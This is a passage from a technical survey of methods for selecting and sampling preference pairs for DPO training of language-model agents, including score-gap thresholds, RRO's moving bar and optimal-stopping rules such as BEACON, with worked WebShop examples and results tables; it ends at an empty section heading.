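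Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) found even less effect in a much wider sweep, reported in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model over three rounds. Each pool held five of the model's own responses and one from GPT-4o, which also graded all six from 0 to 6. Every chosen response had to score at least 5. The win rates below are length-adjusted and measured against GPT-4o. The starting model's win rate was 31.7%.

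| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rejected score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Each row is a single run, and differences of this size could easily be chance. But 1,815 pairs did about as well as 148,764, so a strict threshold seems to be a good way to save training time, even if it doesn't improve the model. The sweep has no unfiltered run, so we can't tell from it whether filtering helps at all. Any benefit may also have come mostly from requiring chosen responses to score at least 5, since Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one.

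### Why a threshold has to change with the scorer

The meaning of a gap of 2 depends on the scorer, because each scorer has its own scale. Khaki and colleagues ran the WebGPT prompts through two reward models with the same architecture, one trained on several preference datasets and the other on WebGPT alone. At a threshold of 0.90, the first gave 12,611 pairs and the second 3,449. The first model's scores were more spread out, so more pairs passed the threshold.

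The number of pairs a threshold removes also depends on the pool of candidates. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes best-versus-worst pairs scored from 1 to 5 and drawn from a pool of models with very unequal abilities. The gap was already at least 2 points in 97.9% of the pairs, so a 2-point threshold would have removed almost none of them. In Tsai and colleagues' sweep, raising the minimum from 1 to 2 removed nearly two thirds of the pairs. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a similar problem with a margin inside the training loss. The margin that left 99.9% of the samples below it was 0.45 for one dataset and 0.90 for another.

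RS-DPO's settings would not work for an agent scored by rollouts. The gap between two WebShop scores cannot exceed 1, and σ(1) is only 0.73, so at τ = 1 all three thresholds would discard every pair. With τ = 0.2, a threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of 0.35, which would keep four of the ten pairs from the sneaker results page. It is simpler to choose what share of pairs to keep, say the top 40%, and set the minimum gap accordingly. This method adjusts to the scale of the scores, but it keeps 40% of the pairs even when most of the gaps are noise.

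### Prompts that give no pairs, and prompts that give dozens

If all the candidates at a prompt score alike, no pair clears the threshold and the prompt drops out of training. Dropping it loses little when the model already does well there. But candidates also score alike when they all fail, or when the scorer can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones, and an agent may need the most help at those steps.

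At the other extreme, a pool of 16 with eight good and eight bad responses can give 64 pairs. Since DPO gives every pair the same initial weight, such a prompt has 64 times the influence of one with a single pair. RS-DPO's counts suggest that this imbalance occurred in practice. Raising the minimum gap from 1.39 to 2.20 cut its pairs from 63,938 to 12,795. If every prompt had the same normal spread of scores, only about 2,500 would have remained. The widest gaps therefore probably came disproportionately from certain prompts, although long-tailed scores within each prompt could produce the same pattern.

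*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits the imbalance by keeping at most four pairs per prompt, those with the largest score gaps, and using no response in more than two pairs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe another model's internal states in words, combines the threshold with best-versus-worst selection. From eight candidates, it takes the highest- and lowest-scored eligible ones and keeps the pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.2. Each input contributes at most one pair, so none can dominate, but inputs without a valid pair still drop out.

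### Accepting pairs at random

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, replace the fixed threshold with a random draw. They keep each pair with probability

p = exp[(gap − largest gap in the pool)/b]

where b is a temperature that controls how selective the rule is. The widest pair has p = 1, so every prompt keeps at least one pair. On the sneaker page, the widest gap is 0.6875 and the next widest is 0.5. With b = 0.1, the second pair has a 15% chance of staying, and the rule keeps 1.3 of the ten pairs on average. With b = 0.5, the chance is 69% and the average is 5.2 pairs.

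Their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as a shopping assistant that calls tools, such as product search. The aim was to make it reason at length only when reasoning helps. Each pool had six candidates, three with written reasoning and three without, and each candidate's score was

c − α × s × t

Here c is 1 for a correct tool call and 0 otherwise, t is the number of sentences of reasoning, s is the share of the pool that is correct, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for reasoning is therefore larger on easy requests.

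| b | Pairs kept | Correct tool calls | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,000 | 84.1% | 237 |
| 0.5 | 86,000 | 86.3% | 233 |
| 0.1 | 53,000 | 89.2% | 88 |
| 0.01 | 28,000 | 89.7% | 85 |
| near 0 | 12,000 | 90.0% | 87 |

As b approaches zero, only the pair with the widest score gap in each pool remains, which amounts to best-versus-worst selection. This selection had the highest accuracy with the fewest pairs. The accuracies in the last three rows are too close to tell apart on 2,510 test calls, but keeping most of the narrow pairs clearly lowered accuracy. The random draw had no visible benefit over taking the best and worst of six candidates.

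All of these runs added an imitation term to the DPO loss. Removing that term had a far bigger effect than any choice of b. When Ge and colleagues removed it at b = 0.1, accuracy fell to 63.8% and the model went back to reasoning on every request.

The formula also handles ties badly. If all six candidates fail, c and s are both zero, so every score and every gap is zero. Since every gap then equals the largest gap, the rule keeps all 15 pairs with arbitrary labels, whereas any positive fixed threshold would discard them. Removing tied pairs first avoids this.

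### Discounting pairs that the model already separates

A wide score gap is less useful if the model already strongly prefers the better action. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) account for this in GAP-DPO, their selection rule from *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. They start by estimating how much one DPO step on a pair would raise the average score of the model's outputs.

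Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log probabilities, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the two scores. The DPO step is then βσ(−h)(g⁺ − g⁻), where h is again the model's margin. The direction that raises the average score, estimated from these two actions alone, is q⁺g⁺ + q⁻g⁻. If the two gradients are roughly perpendicular and have the same squared length C, the overlap between the two directions is C(q⁺ − q⁻), and

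expected improvement ≈ C × β × σ(−h) × (q⁺ − q⁻)

Before training, h is zero for every pair, so the best pair is the one with the widest score gap. This gives best-versus-worst selection some theoretical support if the assumptions hold. These assumptions are more plausible for long texts than for two clicks that differ by one word.

GAP-DPO takes the margin h from an earlier or auxiliary model and picks the pair with the largest σ(−h) × gap. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.6 and a margin of 2, while another has a gap of 0.3 and a margin of −1, so the model currently ranks the wrong action higher. The first pair scores 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07 and the second scores 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.22, so the rule picks the second.

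Jin and colleagues tested this on writing tasks in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model imitates particular users. They drew ten candidates per prompt and scored each by ROUGE, its word overlap with what the user really wrote. These are the ROUGE-1 results, which count single words:

| Task | Widest gap | Gap weighted by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.4478 | 0.4482 |
| Product reviews | 0.4964 | 0.4987 |
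| News headlines | 0.2512 | 0.2644 |
| Book reviews | 0.3829 | 0.3856 |

The weighting helped slightly on all four tasks, but the gain was noticeable only for headlines. On two other overlap measures, it did slightly worse for book reviews. Both rules beat a method that selects pairs by the model's own likelihoods by 0.03 to 0.07 on ROUGE-1, but that comparison favours them because ROUGE was also the selection score. Nearly all of the improvement came from using the score gap rather than from the weighting.

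Favouring pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round has a danger, because sometimes the scorer is the one that is wrong. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example in which a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The language model preferred the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the model's signed margin from the score gap gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabeled pair looks extremely valuable. They therefore subtract the absolute value:

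|score gap| − |model's margin|

The pair now gets 0.7, below the average of 1.3. GAP-DPO has no such safeguard, but σ(−h) can't exceed 1, so a misranked pair gets at most twice the weight of a pair with h = 0, where the model ranks neither action higher.

Huang and colleagues measured the margin with the average log probability per token so that it would differ between pairs before training. They kept the top 40% of an existing dataset by this rule and trained with SimPO. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was higher than with a random 40%, by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model.

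The rule was also tested on new prompts that the model wrote by modifying old ones, with 10,000 selected pairs added to a base of 10,000. With DPO, this beat adding 10,000 ordinary, unselected pairs by only 0.2 points for Llama and 1.3 for Gemma. Pairs selected by score gap alone did 2.7 points worse than the ordinary pairs for Llama and 0.8 better for Gemma. When more prompts are easy to get, adding them may work as well as filtering.

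## Stopping when a candidate passes a bar

A developer can also draw fewer candidates by scoring each one as it is sampled and stopping once one reaches a set score, the bar. Easy steps then need only one or two draws, and harder steps get more.

### Waiting for the first pass

If each draw passes the bar with probability p, the first pass comes at draw k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, so

expected number of draws = 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)p + 3 × (1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

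When one query in five passes, it takes an average of five draws to find one that passes, but the number varies a lot. Four draws are enough 59% of the time, and 11% of the time it takes more than ten.

Capping the number of draws at N prevents very long waits and lowers the average to [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p. For p = 0.2 and a cap of five, that is 3.4 draws. The chance of finding a passing query is 67%, the same as with a fixed pool of five, because drawing stops early only after a query passes.

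The cap matters more when p differs between prefixes. If p is 0.4 at half of them and 0.1 at the other half, the average wait is (2.5 + 10)/2 = 6.25 draws, rather than the four draws that the average p of 0.25 would suggest. Without a cap, sampling would go on forever at a prefix where the model never produces a passing action.

Stopping at the first candidate that passes a bar can give better chosen actions than drawing a fixed number, even though that candidate isn't necessarily the best the model could produce. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bar of 0.8 takes five draws on average, and the chosen action averages 0.9. The best of a fixed five averages 0.83. The bar does better because it stops drawing at prefixes where a candidate passes early and uses those draws at prefixes where none has passed yet. However, the first draw passes 20% of the time, which leaves no rejected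 action to complete the pair.

In practice, the bar is hard to set because a candidate may easily score 0.8 on the last page of a purchase but be unable to reach that score after a bad search.

Pass/fail tasks avoid this problem because the bar is a pass. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to mathematics problems in reinforcement learning. The method draws four responses to each problem, and four more only if the first four are all wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way used an average of 5.7 responses per problem, compared with 8 for ordinary GRPO, and its average score on four benchmarks was 43.1, compared with 42.2. Generating the responses took about 200 seconds per training step instead of 250.

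Responses are drawn in batches because hardware can generate several at once. If each response passes the bar with probability p = 0.5, batches of four use 4.3 responses on average, compared with 2 for single draws, but they need only 1.07 rounds instead of 2.

If all eight responses are wrong, the method reuses a correct response that the model gave to the same problem earlier in training. This happened for about 10% of problems in later steps. For preference pairs, a stored success could serve as the chosen action if the same prefix comes up again. That works for whole responses to a fixed set of prompts, but an agent rarely returns to the same history unless the developer has stored it.

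### One success and one failure

A preference pair needs something to reject, so for pass/fail tasks a better rule is to stop once there is one success and one failure. The first draw is a success with probability p, after which a failure takes 1/(1 − p) more draws on average. Otherwise, a success takes 1/p more. Therefore

expected number of draws = 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

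| Success rate p | Expected draws |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 100 |

With pass/fail scores, stopping once one candidate has passed and another has failed doesn't narrow the score gap, because further candidates can't widen it. If each candidate passes with probability p = 0.5, drawing up to five gives a pair 94% of the time, the same as always drawing five, but takes only 2.9 draws on average.

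The closest recent use is again in reinforcement learning. GRPO also needs contrast, because a group of responses that all pass or all fail gives no training signal. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares two stopping rules. Under one, sampling stops after a set number of correct responses. Under the other, called balanced, it stops after a set number of correct and a set number of incorrect ones. With either rule, the method draws up to 32 responses per problem, in rounds, and then trains on four of them, two correct and two incorrect where possible.

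These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Sampling rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed groups of 4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed groups of 8 | 46.1 |
| Fixed groups of 16 | 47.3 |
| Stop after enough correct responses | 46.1 |
| Stop after enough of both | 47.6 |

The balanced rule matched groups of 16 while drawing roughly 8 to 10 responses per problem. It also scored higher than the correct-only rule on the three other models tested, though by as little as 0.2 points. Xiong, Ye and colleagues explain that a model that has become good at the training problems quickly produces enough correct responses, so the correct-only rule stops before drawing an incorrect one.

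The compute used by the balanced rule during training followed the pattern in the formula. It was high early on, when successes were rare, then fell, and rose again after about 300 steps because failures had become rare. Each training step took 290 seconds with the balanced rule and 102 with fixed groups of four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, whose updates take up more of each step, the times were 375 and 236 seconds.

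A developer who builds DPO pairs this way should probably not pursue failures for as long, because at p = 0.99 the rule needs about 100 draws to correct one rare mistake. The rule also needs each candidate's result to be a true pass or fail. If the result comes from a single rollout after a click, a later error can cause a good click to be marked as a failure.

### A bar that moves with the agent

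Process rewards are graded, and the achievable score changes from step to step. Wang and colleagues therefore let the agent's previous action set the bar. In their method, Reward Rising Optimization or RRO, each step works as follows:

1. Take the process reward of the previous action as the bar.
2. Sample one candidate for the next action and score it with rollouts.
3. If its score is below the bar, sample another. If it equals or beats the bar, stop.
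4. Label the candidate that passed as chosen and the lowest-scored candidate as rejected.

DPO then trains the agent on these pairs.

In the sneaker task, the search query had a process reward of 0.875, so that is the bar on the results page. Suppose the first draw goes to the next page of results (0.75), the second opens the rain boots (0.25) and the third opens the waterproof trail sneaker (0.9375). Sampling stops there, after 12 rollouts instead of the 20 used earlier, and the pair is the same as the one from the full pool. If the agent executes the chosen click, 0.9375 becomes the bar on the product page.

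After a bad query with a process reward of 0.125, the bar would be 0.125. The moving bar accepts any action that doesn't make things worse, while a fixed bar of 0.8 might never be reached from there. The moving bar therefore makes it possible to build pairs for recovering from mistakes, but a chosen action can be poor in absolute terms.

### Why a passing action must exist, and why it may be rare

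The case for RRO depends on there always being a next action that passes. The previous action's process reward estimates how well the agent will do from that point on, averaged over everything it might do next. If V is an action's true value and x is the new prefix, then

V(previous action) = π(a₁|x) × V(a₁) + π(a₂|x) × V(a₂) + …

An average can't exceed all of its terms, so at least one next action must be worth at least as much as the previous one. In other words, a candidate passes if it is at least as good as the agent's average action at that prefix.

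The argument assumes that the same agent samples the candidates and runs the rollouts, that the scores are exact, and that an action always leads to the same page. In a real shop, a click might lead to an available pair of sneakers half the time and to a sold-out notice otherwise. The click's value averages the two cases, so after the notice appears, every next action may score below the bar.

Even when a passing action exists, it can be rare. In each of these cases the next actions average 0.5, so the bar is 0.5:

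| Possible next actions | Expected draws |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (half the time) or 0.1 (half the time) | 2 |
| 1.0 (5% of the time) or 0.474 (95%) | 20 |
| 0.526 (95% of the time) or 0 (5%) | 1.05 |

In the second case, five draws find the good action only 23% of the time. In the third case, the agent occasionally makes one disastrous mistake at a step. A pair that discourages this mistake could be valuable, but the rule nearly always stops at the first draw without sampling the mistake.

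Some evidence suggests that the third case is realistic. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 27 openings from one shared prefix in a mathematics problem and ran 16 continuations from each. The median opening led to a correct answer 94% of the time, and only two openings led to a correct answer half the time or less. With values like these, most openings would be better than average, so RRO would usually stop at once.

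### What RRO competes with

Wang and colleagues compare RRO with a fixed pool of five candidates and with two earlier ways of building pairs for agents, ETO and IPR. ETO and IPR both start with an agent trained to imitate successful demonstrations.

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ETO. The agent attempts every training task once, and ETO pairs the whole attempt with the demonstration for that task. Whichever of the two has the higher final reward is the chosen one, and ETO discards pairs with equal rewards. After DPO, the improved agent can attempt the tasks again to supply new failures. ETO needs no rollouts from intermediate steps, so it takes little compute. It raised the average WebShop reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 63.1 to 67.4. On simulated science experiments of a kind absent from training, the reward rose from 53.0 to 65.0.

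IPR, the step-level method from *Watch Every Step!*, takes the better action from a demonstration and the worse one from the agent. At each step, it gives the agent the demonstration up to that point and lets it continue. It then compares the process reward of the agent's next action with that of the demonstrated action, which serves as the bar. It keeps a pair only if the agent's action scores lower by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower final reward.

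IPR used gap thresholds of 0.01 for WebShop, 0.1 for InterCode-SQL (answering questions by querying a database), and 0.5 for ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). With WebShop's coarse scores and five rollouts, a threshold of 0.01 probably removes little besides ties. Each IPR pair includes everything from the disputed step to the end of the attempt, so it doesn't isolate one action as RRO's pairs do.

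IPR trains on these pairs, on ETO-style pairs of whole attempts, and on the successful sequences themselves. With the same Llama model, Xiong, Song and colleagues report average rewards of 71.3 on WebShop and 61.3 on InterCode-SQL, compared with 67.4 and 57.2 for ETO. Training took three times as long. Without the imitation term, the InterCode-SQL reward fell to 31.7.

### The results with Gemma

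Wang and colleagues ran all of these methods on Gemma 2, with these results:

| Method | WebShop reward | Samples | InterCode-SQL reward | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.94 | 0 | 45.33 | 0 |
| ETO | 52.34 | 1 | 47.13 | 1 |
| IPR | 61.39 | 4 | 52.39 | 3 |
| Fixed pool | 61.20 | 5 | 54.68 | 5 |
| RRO | 62.91 | 1.86 | 55.08 | 1.64 |

RRO has the highest reward on both tasks and draws about a third as many candidates as the fixed pool. IPR's sample counts of 4 and 3 may not be comparable, because IPR explores once per training round and these are probably the numbers of rounds.

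Stopping early could substantially reduce the number of actions. In the ten-step task with four rollouts per candidate, a fixed pool of five candidates per step took 950 actions. If the average were 1.86 candidates at every step, the total would be about 353.

That figure assumes that setting the bar takes no extra rollouts, which is true if the agent executes the chosen candidate, because its score is already known. If the agent executes some other action, that action needs four rollouts of its own to set the next bar, which adds 180 actions over the task. The first step has no previous action, so its bar would have to come from rollouts that start at the instruction.

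The differences in reward are less convincing because the results have no error bars. RRO leads the fixed pool by 1.71 points on WebShop and by 0.40 on InterCode-SQL. Xiong, Song and colleagues used 200 test tasks for WebShop. If the Gemma experiments used the same number, and rewards had a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, each WebShop average would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than RRO's lead there. Training also varies. When Wang and colleagues raised IPR's sample count on InterCode-SQL from 3 to 5, its reward fell from 52.39 to 42.5, a change far larger than RRO's lead.

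The comparison also lacks a fixed pool of two, which would take about as much sampling as RRO. Without it, we can't tell from the table whether the stopping rule helps or two candidates per step are simply enough for these tasks. Xiao and colleagues' chatbots gained 9 to 13 points when the pool grew from two candidates to five, so pools of two may well be too small, but nobody has shown this for WebShop.

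### How many steps stop at the first draw

If the first candidate passes the bar, it is the only action in the pool. It has both the highest and the lowest score, so the published algorithm returns it as both chosen and rejected. The DPO update is zero because the two outputs are identical.

The average number of draws indicates how often this happens. The following is a derivation from the reported averages, not a result in the paper. Assume that draws are independent and that there is no cap. At a prefix where candidates pass with probability p, the wait averages 1/p draws, and the first draw passes with probability p. For any mixture of prefixes, the average of p is at least 1 divided by the average of 1/p. The share of prefixes that stop at the first draw is therefore at least

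1/1.86 = 54% on WebShop and 1/1.64 = 61% on InterCode-SQL

These are minimums, reached when p is the same for every prefix. If half of the WebShop prefixes always passed on the first draw and the rest needed 2.72 draws on average, the mean would still be 1.86, but 68% of prefixes would stop on the first draw.

Under these assumptions, RRO gets a usable pair from fewer than half of its steps. If that is right, it matched the fixed pool with far fewer pairs. But a simple calculation suggests that the rule is not especially efficient per pair. If true values follow a normal distribution and the scores are exact, half of all draws pass. RRO then averages two draws per prefix and gets a pair from half of the prefixes, so each pair takes four draws and has an average gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. Fixed pools of four, drawn at half as many prefixes, would take the same number of draws and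 give the same number of pairs, with an average gap of 2.06 standard deviations.

Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the low draw counts. Wang and colleagues divided agents' attempts into thirds and measured how often an action had a higher process reward than the one before. For the agent with imitation training only, the shares were:

| Part of the attempt | WebShop | InterCode-SQL |
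|---|---|---|
| First third | 1.33% | 15.67% |
| Middle third | 32.75% | 41.75% |
| Final third | 9.00% | 40.87% |

If candidates had to beat the bar, these rates would imply an average of about 30 draws on WebShop and 3.7 on InterCode-SQL. The reported averages are 1.86 and 1.64 draws.

Ties could explain the difference, because the measurement counts only rising rewards, while the algorithm also accepts a candidate that equals the bar. If so, most of the candidates that passed on WebShop were ties.

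A cap of two draws would also explain it. The average would then be 2 − p, where p is the chance that the first draw passes. Averaging the three shares gives p = 14% for WebShop and 33% for InterCode-SQL, which predicts 1.86 and 1.67 draws. These are very close to the reported figures, though that may be a coincidence. If there was such a cap, the 54% estimate doesn't apply, and RRO was nearly the same as a fixed pool of two. The code would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues appear not to have released it, and the paper hasn't been revised since its first version in May 2025.

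After RRO training, the share of rising actions went up by 2 to 7 points on InterCode-SQL. On WebShop, it rose by about 1 point in the last two thirds of attempts and fell slightly in the first third. This share is a questionable measure of success, because an agent that always takes the best action has the same value at every step, so its rewards would never rise.

### Noise in the bar

The existence argument concerns true values, but the algorithm compares two estimates. In reasoning tasks, a few rollouts are often too few to tell neighbouring steps apart. Xiong, Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct answer before and after individual steps, for three models on five mathematics benchmarks. With 16 rollouts at each point, only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes were statistically distinguishable from zero.

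The number of rollouts needed at each point, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ around a success rate p, is roughly

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a typical change in their data, this gives about 1,600. Fewer rollouts are needed for an agent whose actions have large effects. A click that lowers the success rate from 75% to 25% needs only about a dozen at each point. WebShop has both kinds of step, since opening the wrong product lowers the success rate a lot, but going to the next page of results may hardly change it.

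IPR compared the order its scores gave each pair on WebShop with a separate, hand-written scoring of pages. The two agreed at most 82% of the time, even though every pair had a gap of at least 0.35. RRO requires no minimum gap at the bar, so its decisions should be less reliable than IPR's.

Noise can also cut sampling short. Suppose 5% of next actions are worth 1.0, the rest are worth 0.474, and each candidate is scored with four pass/fail rollouts. An ordinary action scores 0.5 or more 65% of the time. With the bar at exactly 0.5, sampling stops after 1.5 draws on average, compared with 20 without noise, but the chosen action is ordinary 92% of the time. A low average number of draws is therefore not evidence that the rule finds good actions quickly.

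The opposite problem appears if the chosen candidate's score becomes the next step's bar. A candidate is more likely to pass when its rollouts were lucky, so its score tends to be too high, which makes the next bar too high as well. Suppose every action at every step succeeds half the time, the first bar is 0.5, and each candidate gets four rollouts. The rule then takes an average of 1.5 draws at the first step, 3.4 at the second, 5.4 at the third and 8.8 at the fifth. The bar can only rise, and once it reaches 1, each step takes 16 draws on average, even though all the actions are equally good. Scoring the chosen action again with fresh rollouts before using its score as the bar would prevent this.

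When the bar is zero, accepting ties stops sampling where the agent most needs help. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time from some point, all four rollouts from there fail 66% of the time. The bar is then zero, so every candidate passes and the rule stops after one draw. Requiring a strictly higher score would fix this but would make a bar of 1 impossible to pass. A simpler fix is to accept ties except when the bar is zero.

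A less noisy alternative is to compare each step with the start of the task. In the example that Xiong, Liu and colleagues analyse in detail, the success rate fell from 89% to 19% over a series of steps, although no single change was distinguishable from noise. They therefore set the bar at a fixed fraction of the starting success rate. With an allowed loss of 30%, a problem that starts at 80% has a bar of 56% throughout. They run more rollouts for steps too close to the bar, and leave a step out of the training data if the result is still unclear. The starting rate is needed only once per task, so a developer can use more rollouts to estimate it well.

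They use these labels to train the model to accept or reject its own next step while it solves a problem. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 64.6% and the amount of generated text by 21%. Rejecting steps at random left accuracy at 54.5%. The experiment doesn't involve DPO pairs, but it shows that a bar can be useful when the accept-or-reject decision is good enough.

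### A minimum and a maximum number of draws

Most of RRO's practical problems have a simple remedy: always draw at least two different candidates, and never more than some maximum. The minimum guarantees that there are two actions to compare. Without a maximum, it changes the expected number of draws from 1/p to

1/p + p

because the extra draw happens only when the first candidate passes. If p is 0.54 at every prefix, the average rises from 1.86 to 2.4. In the normally distributed example, the average is 2.5 draws and the gap averages about 1.5 standard deviations. Fixed pools of two and three give 1.13 and 1.69, so the stopping rule is only slightly better than mixing the two sizes. It should help more when prefixes differ a lot in difficulty.

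When both of the first two candidates pass, the rejected action may also be good. The developer can filter out such pairs by requiring a minimum score gap, or keep drawing until one candidate falls below the bar. Continuing to draw applies the one-success-one-failure rule to graded scores, and would catch more of the rare, disastrous mistakes.

Five is a reasonable maximum to start with. If each candidate has a probability p = 0.54 of passing, drawing at least two and at most five takes 2.4 draws on average, and none passes only 2% of the time. With p = 0.2, the average is 3.6 draws, and none passes 33% of the time. The developer needs a fallback for those cases. Xiong, Liu and colleagues also cap the attempts at each step, and when none passes, their system continues with the highest-scoring one. For training data, the best and worst of the five can still form a pair if their scores are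 far enough apart.

Their system also limits the total number of rejections in each attempt, so a few difficult steps can't use up all the compute. A data-building run could set a similar limit for each task. Neither limit depends on how much another draw is likely to improve a particular pair. Accounting for that would require an estimate of the expected gain.

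## Stopping when another candidate is not worth its cost

Reward Rising Optimization bases its stopping threshold on the previous action, regardless of the cost of another draw, whereas search theory, a branch of economics, derives the threshold from that cost.

George Stigler asked in 1961 how many sellers a buyer should visit to find a low price when every visit takes time. Stigler's buyer fixes the number in advance, much as a developer fixes N, the number of candidates to draw. In 1979 Martin Weitzman solved a version in which the searcher examines one option at a time and decides after each whether to continue. Weitzman's options are closed boxes, each with an opening cost and an unknown prize. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each response from a language model as a box of this kind.

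Let z be the best score so far and X the score of the next draw. The draw helps only if X is higher than z, so its expected improvement is the average of X − z, counting every lower result as zero. If c is the cost of a draw, in the same units as the scores, the best rule is to

continue while E[max(X − z, 0)] > c

As z rises, the expected improvement falls, so the rule amounts to a bar at the score where the two sides are equal.

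An action that the model has already sampled can still go into a pair ten draws later. In the secretary problem, an employer must accept or reject each applicant on the spot and cannot go back to a rejected one. The usual solution to that problem, which is to reject the first 37% of applicants and then take the next one who is better than all of them, is therefore unnecessary here.

### A worked example

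For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, Skufca and ben-Avraham give the expected improvement as s × v(z), where z is now the number of standard deviations by which the best score exceeds the mean, and

v(z) = φ(z) − z × [1 − Φ(z)]

Suppose another draw is worth making only if it is expected to raise the best score by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Solving v(z) = 0.1 gives z = 0.90, so sampling should stop at the first score at least 0.90 standard deviations above the mean. Each draw reaches that threshold with probability 0.183, so sampling takes 5.5 draws on average.

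The best fixed number of candidates, N, comes from a similar comparison made in advance. The sixth candidate raises the average top score by 0.104, which is enough to justify its cost, but the seventh raises it by only 0.085, which is not, so N should be 6.

| Rule | Average draws | Average top score | Top score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw 6 | 6 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Stop at 0.90 | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.90 |

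The stopping rule finds a better candidate with slightly fewer draws. A fixed pool would need eight or nine candidates to reach an average of 1.45.

On the sneaker results page, the five clicks had a mean score of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.26. If those figures were known in advance and sampling each click carried a penalty of 0.026 reward points, the stopping threshold would be about 0.85, and only the waterproof trail sneaker, at 0.9375, would exceed it.

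For an agent scored by rollouts, c should change during the task. In the ten-step example with four rollouts per candidate, a candidate took 37 actions at the first step and 5 at the ninth. If c is 0.1 standard deviations at the first step and the scores are equally spread out at both steps, c is 0.0135 at the ninth, and the rule takes about 29 draws instead of 5.5. The first query may have a much wider spread of outcomes than the ninth click, which would bring the two draw counts closer together. It is still sensible to cap the number of draws.

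Noisy scores justify fewer draws because noise lowers what each draw can gain. Suppose half of the variance in measured scores is noise, and c is still 0.1 standard deviations of the true values. Under Skufca and ben-Avraham's version of the formula for noisy measurements, the best rule takes 4.2 draws on average and nets 0.50, compared with 0.90 without noise. A developer who mistakes the noise for real variation will take 7.2 draws on average and net 0.41.

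### Learning the distribution while sampling

These calculations assume a known mean and spread. At a new prefix, nobody knows either, so the same draws have to supply both the candidates and the estimate of how much better the next one might be. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, combine the two tasks. They assume that scores at a prompt follow a normal distribution, start with no information about its mean or spread, and update both after every draw. The procedure is:

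1. Draw three candidates and score them.
2. Compute the mean μ and predictive spread σ from the scores so far.
3. Express the best score as ẑ = (best − μ)/σ.
4. Look up an index h for ẑ, the number of draws made and the maximum number allowed.
5. Stop if h ≤ c/σ. Otherwise draw another candidate and return to step 2.

With no prior information, σ simplifies to the sample standard deviation times √(1 + 1/k), where k is the number of draws and the extra factor allows for error in the estimated mean. The next score then follows a Student t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially when k is small. After two draws, the tails are so heavy that the expected improvement is infinite, so the method needs at least three draws.

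The index h is the cost, in units of σ, at which stopping and continuing are equally good. It has to be computed backwards from the last permitted draw, because each draw also improves the estimate of the distribution, which helps with later decisions. The table of h values depends only on the maximum number of draws, so it can be computed once and used for every prompt. When more draws remain, the rule continues at higher costs, though the number remaining would not matter if the distribution were known.

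If only one more draw is allowed after the first three, the index has a simple form, which follows from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom:

h = [√(2 + ẑ²) − ẑ]/2

The three clicks in the moving-bar example scored 0.75, 0.25 and 0.9375. Their mean is 0.65 and σ is 0.41, so ẑ is 0.71 and h is 0.44. The expected improvement is 0.44 × 0.41, or 0.18, about three times what a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would give. An improvement of 0.18 is also impossible, because WebShop scores stop at 1 and no click can improve on 0.9375 by more than 0.0625. An agent developer who uses this rule with bounded scores should at least cap the expected improvement at the difference between the maximum score and the best score so far.

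Another problem is that one terrible response widens σ and makes further sampling look more promising than it is. Wan and colleagues therefore replace any score in the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution with the current mean when they update μ and σ. They leave high scores unchanged. The replacement has little effect early on, because it doesn't apply to the first three draws and the fourth score must fall about seven σ below the mean to be replaced.

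They also describe a version for pass/fail scores. It stops at the first pass, since nothing can score higher, and otherwise continues while the predicted chance of a pass exceeds c. If the developer starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, the predicted chance after f failures in a row is 1/(f + 2). With c = 0.1, the rule therefore stops after eight failures, whereas simply waiting for a first pass sets no limit on the number of draws.

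### Results with three models

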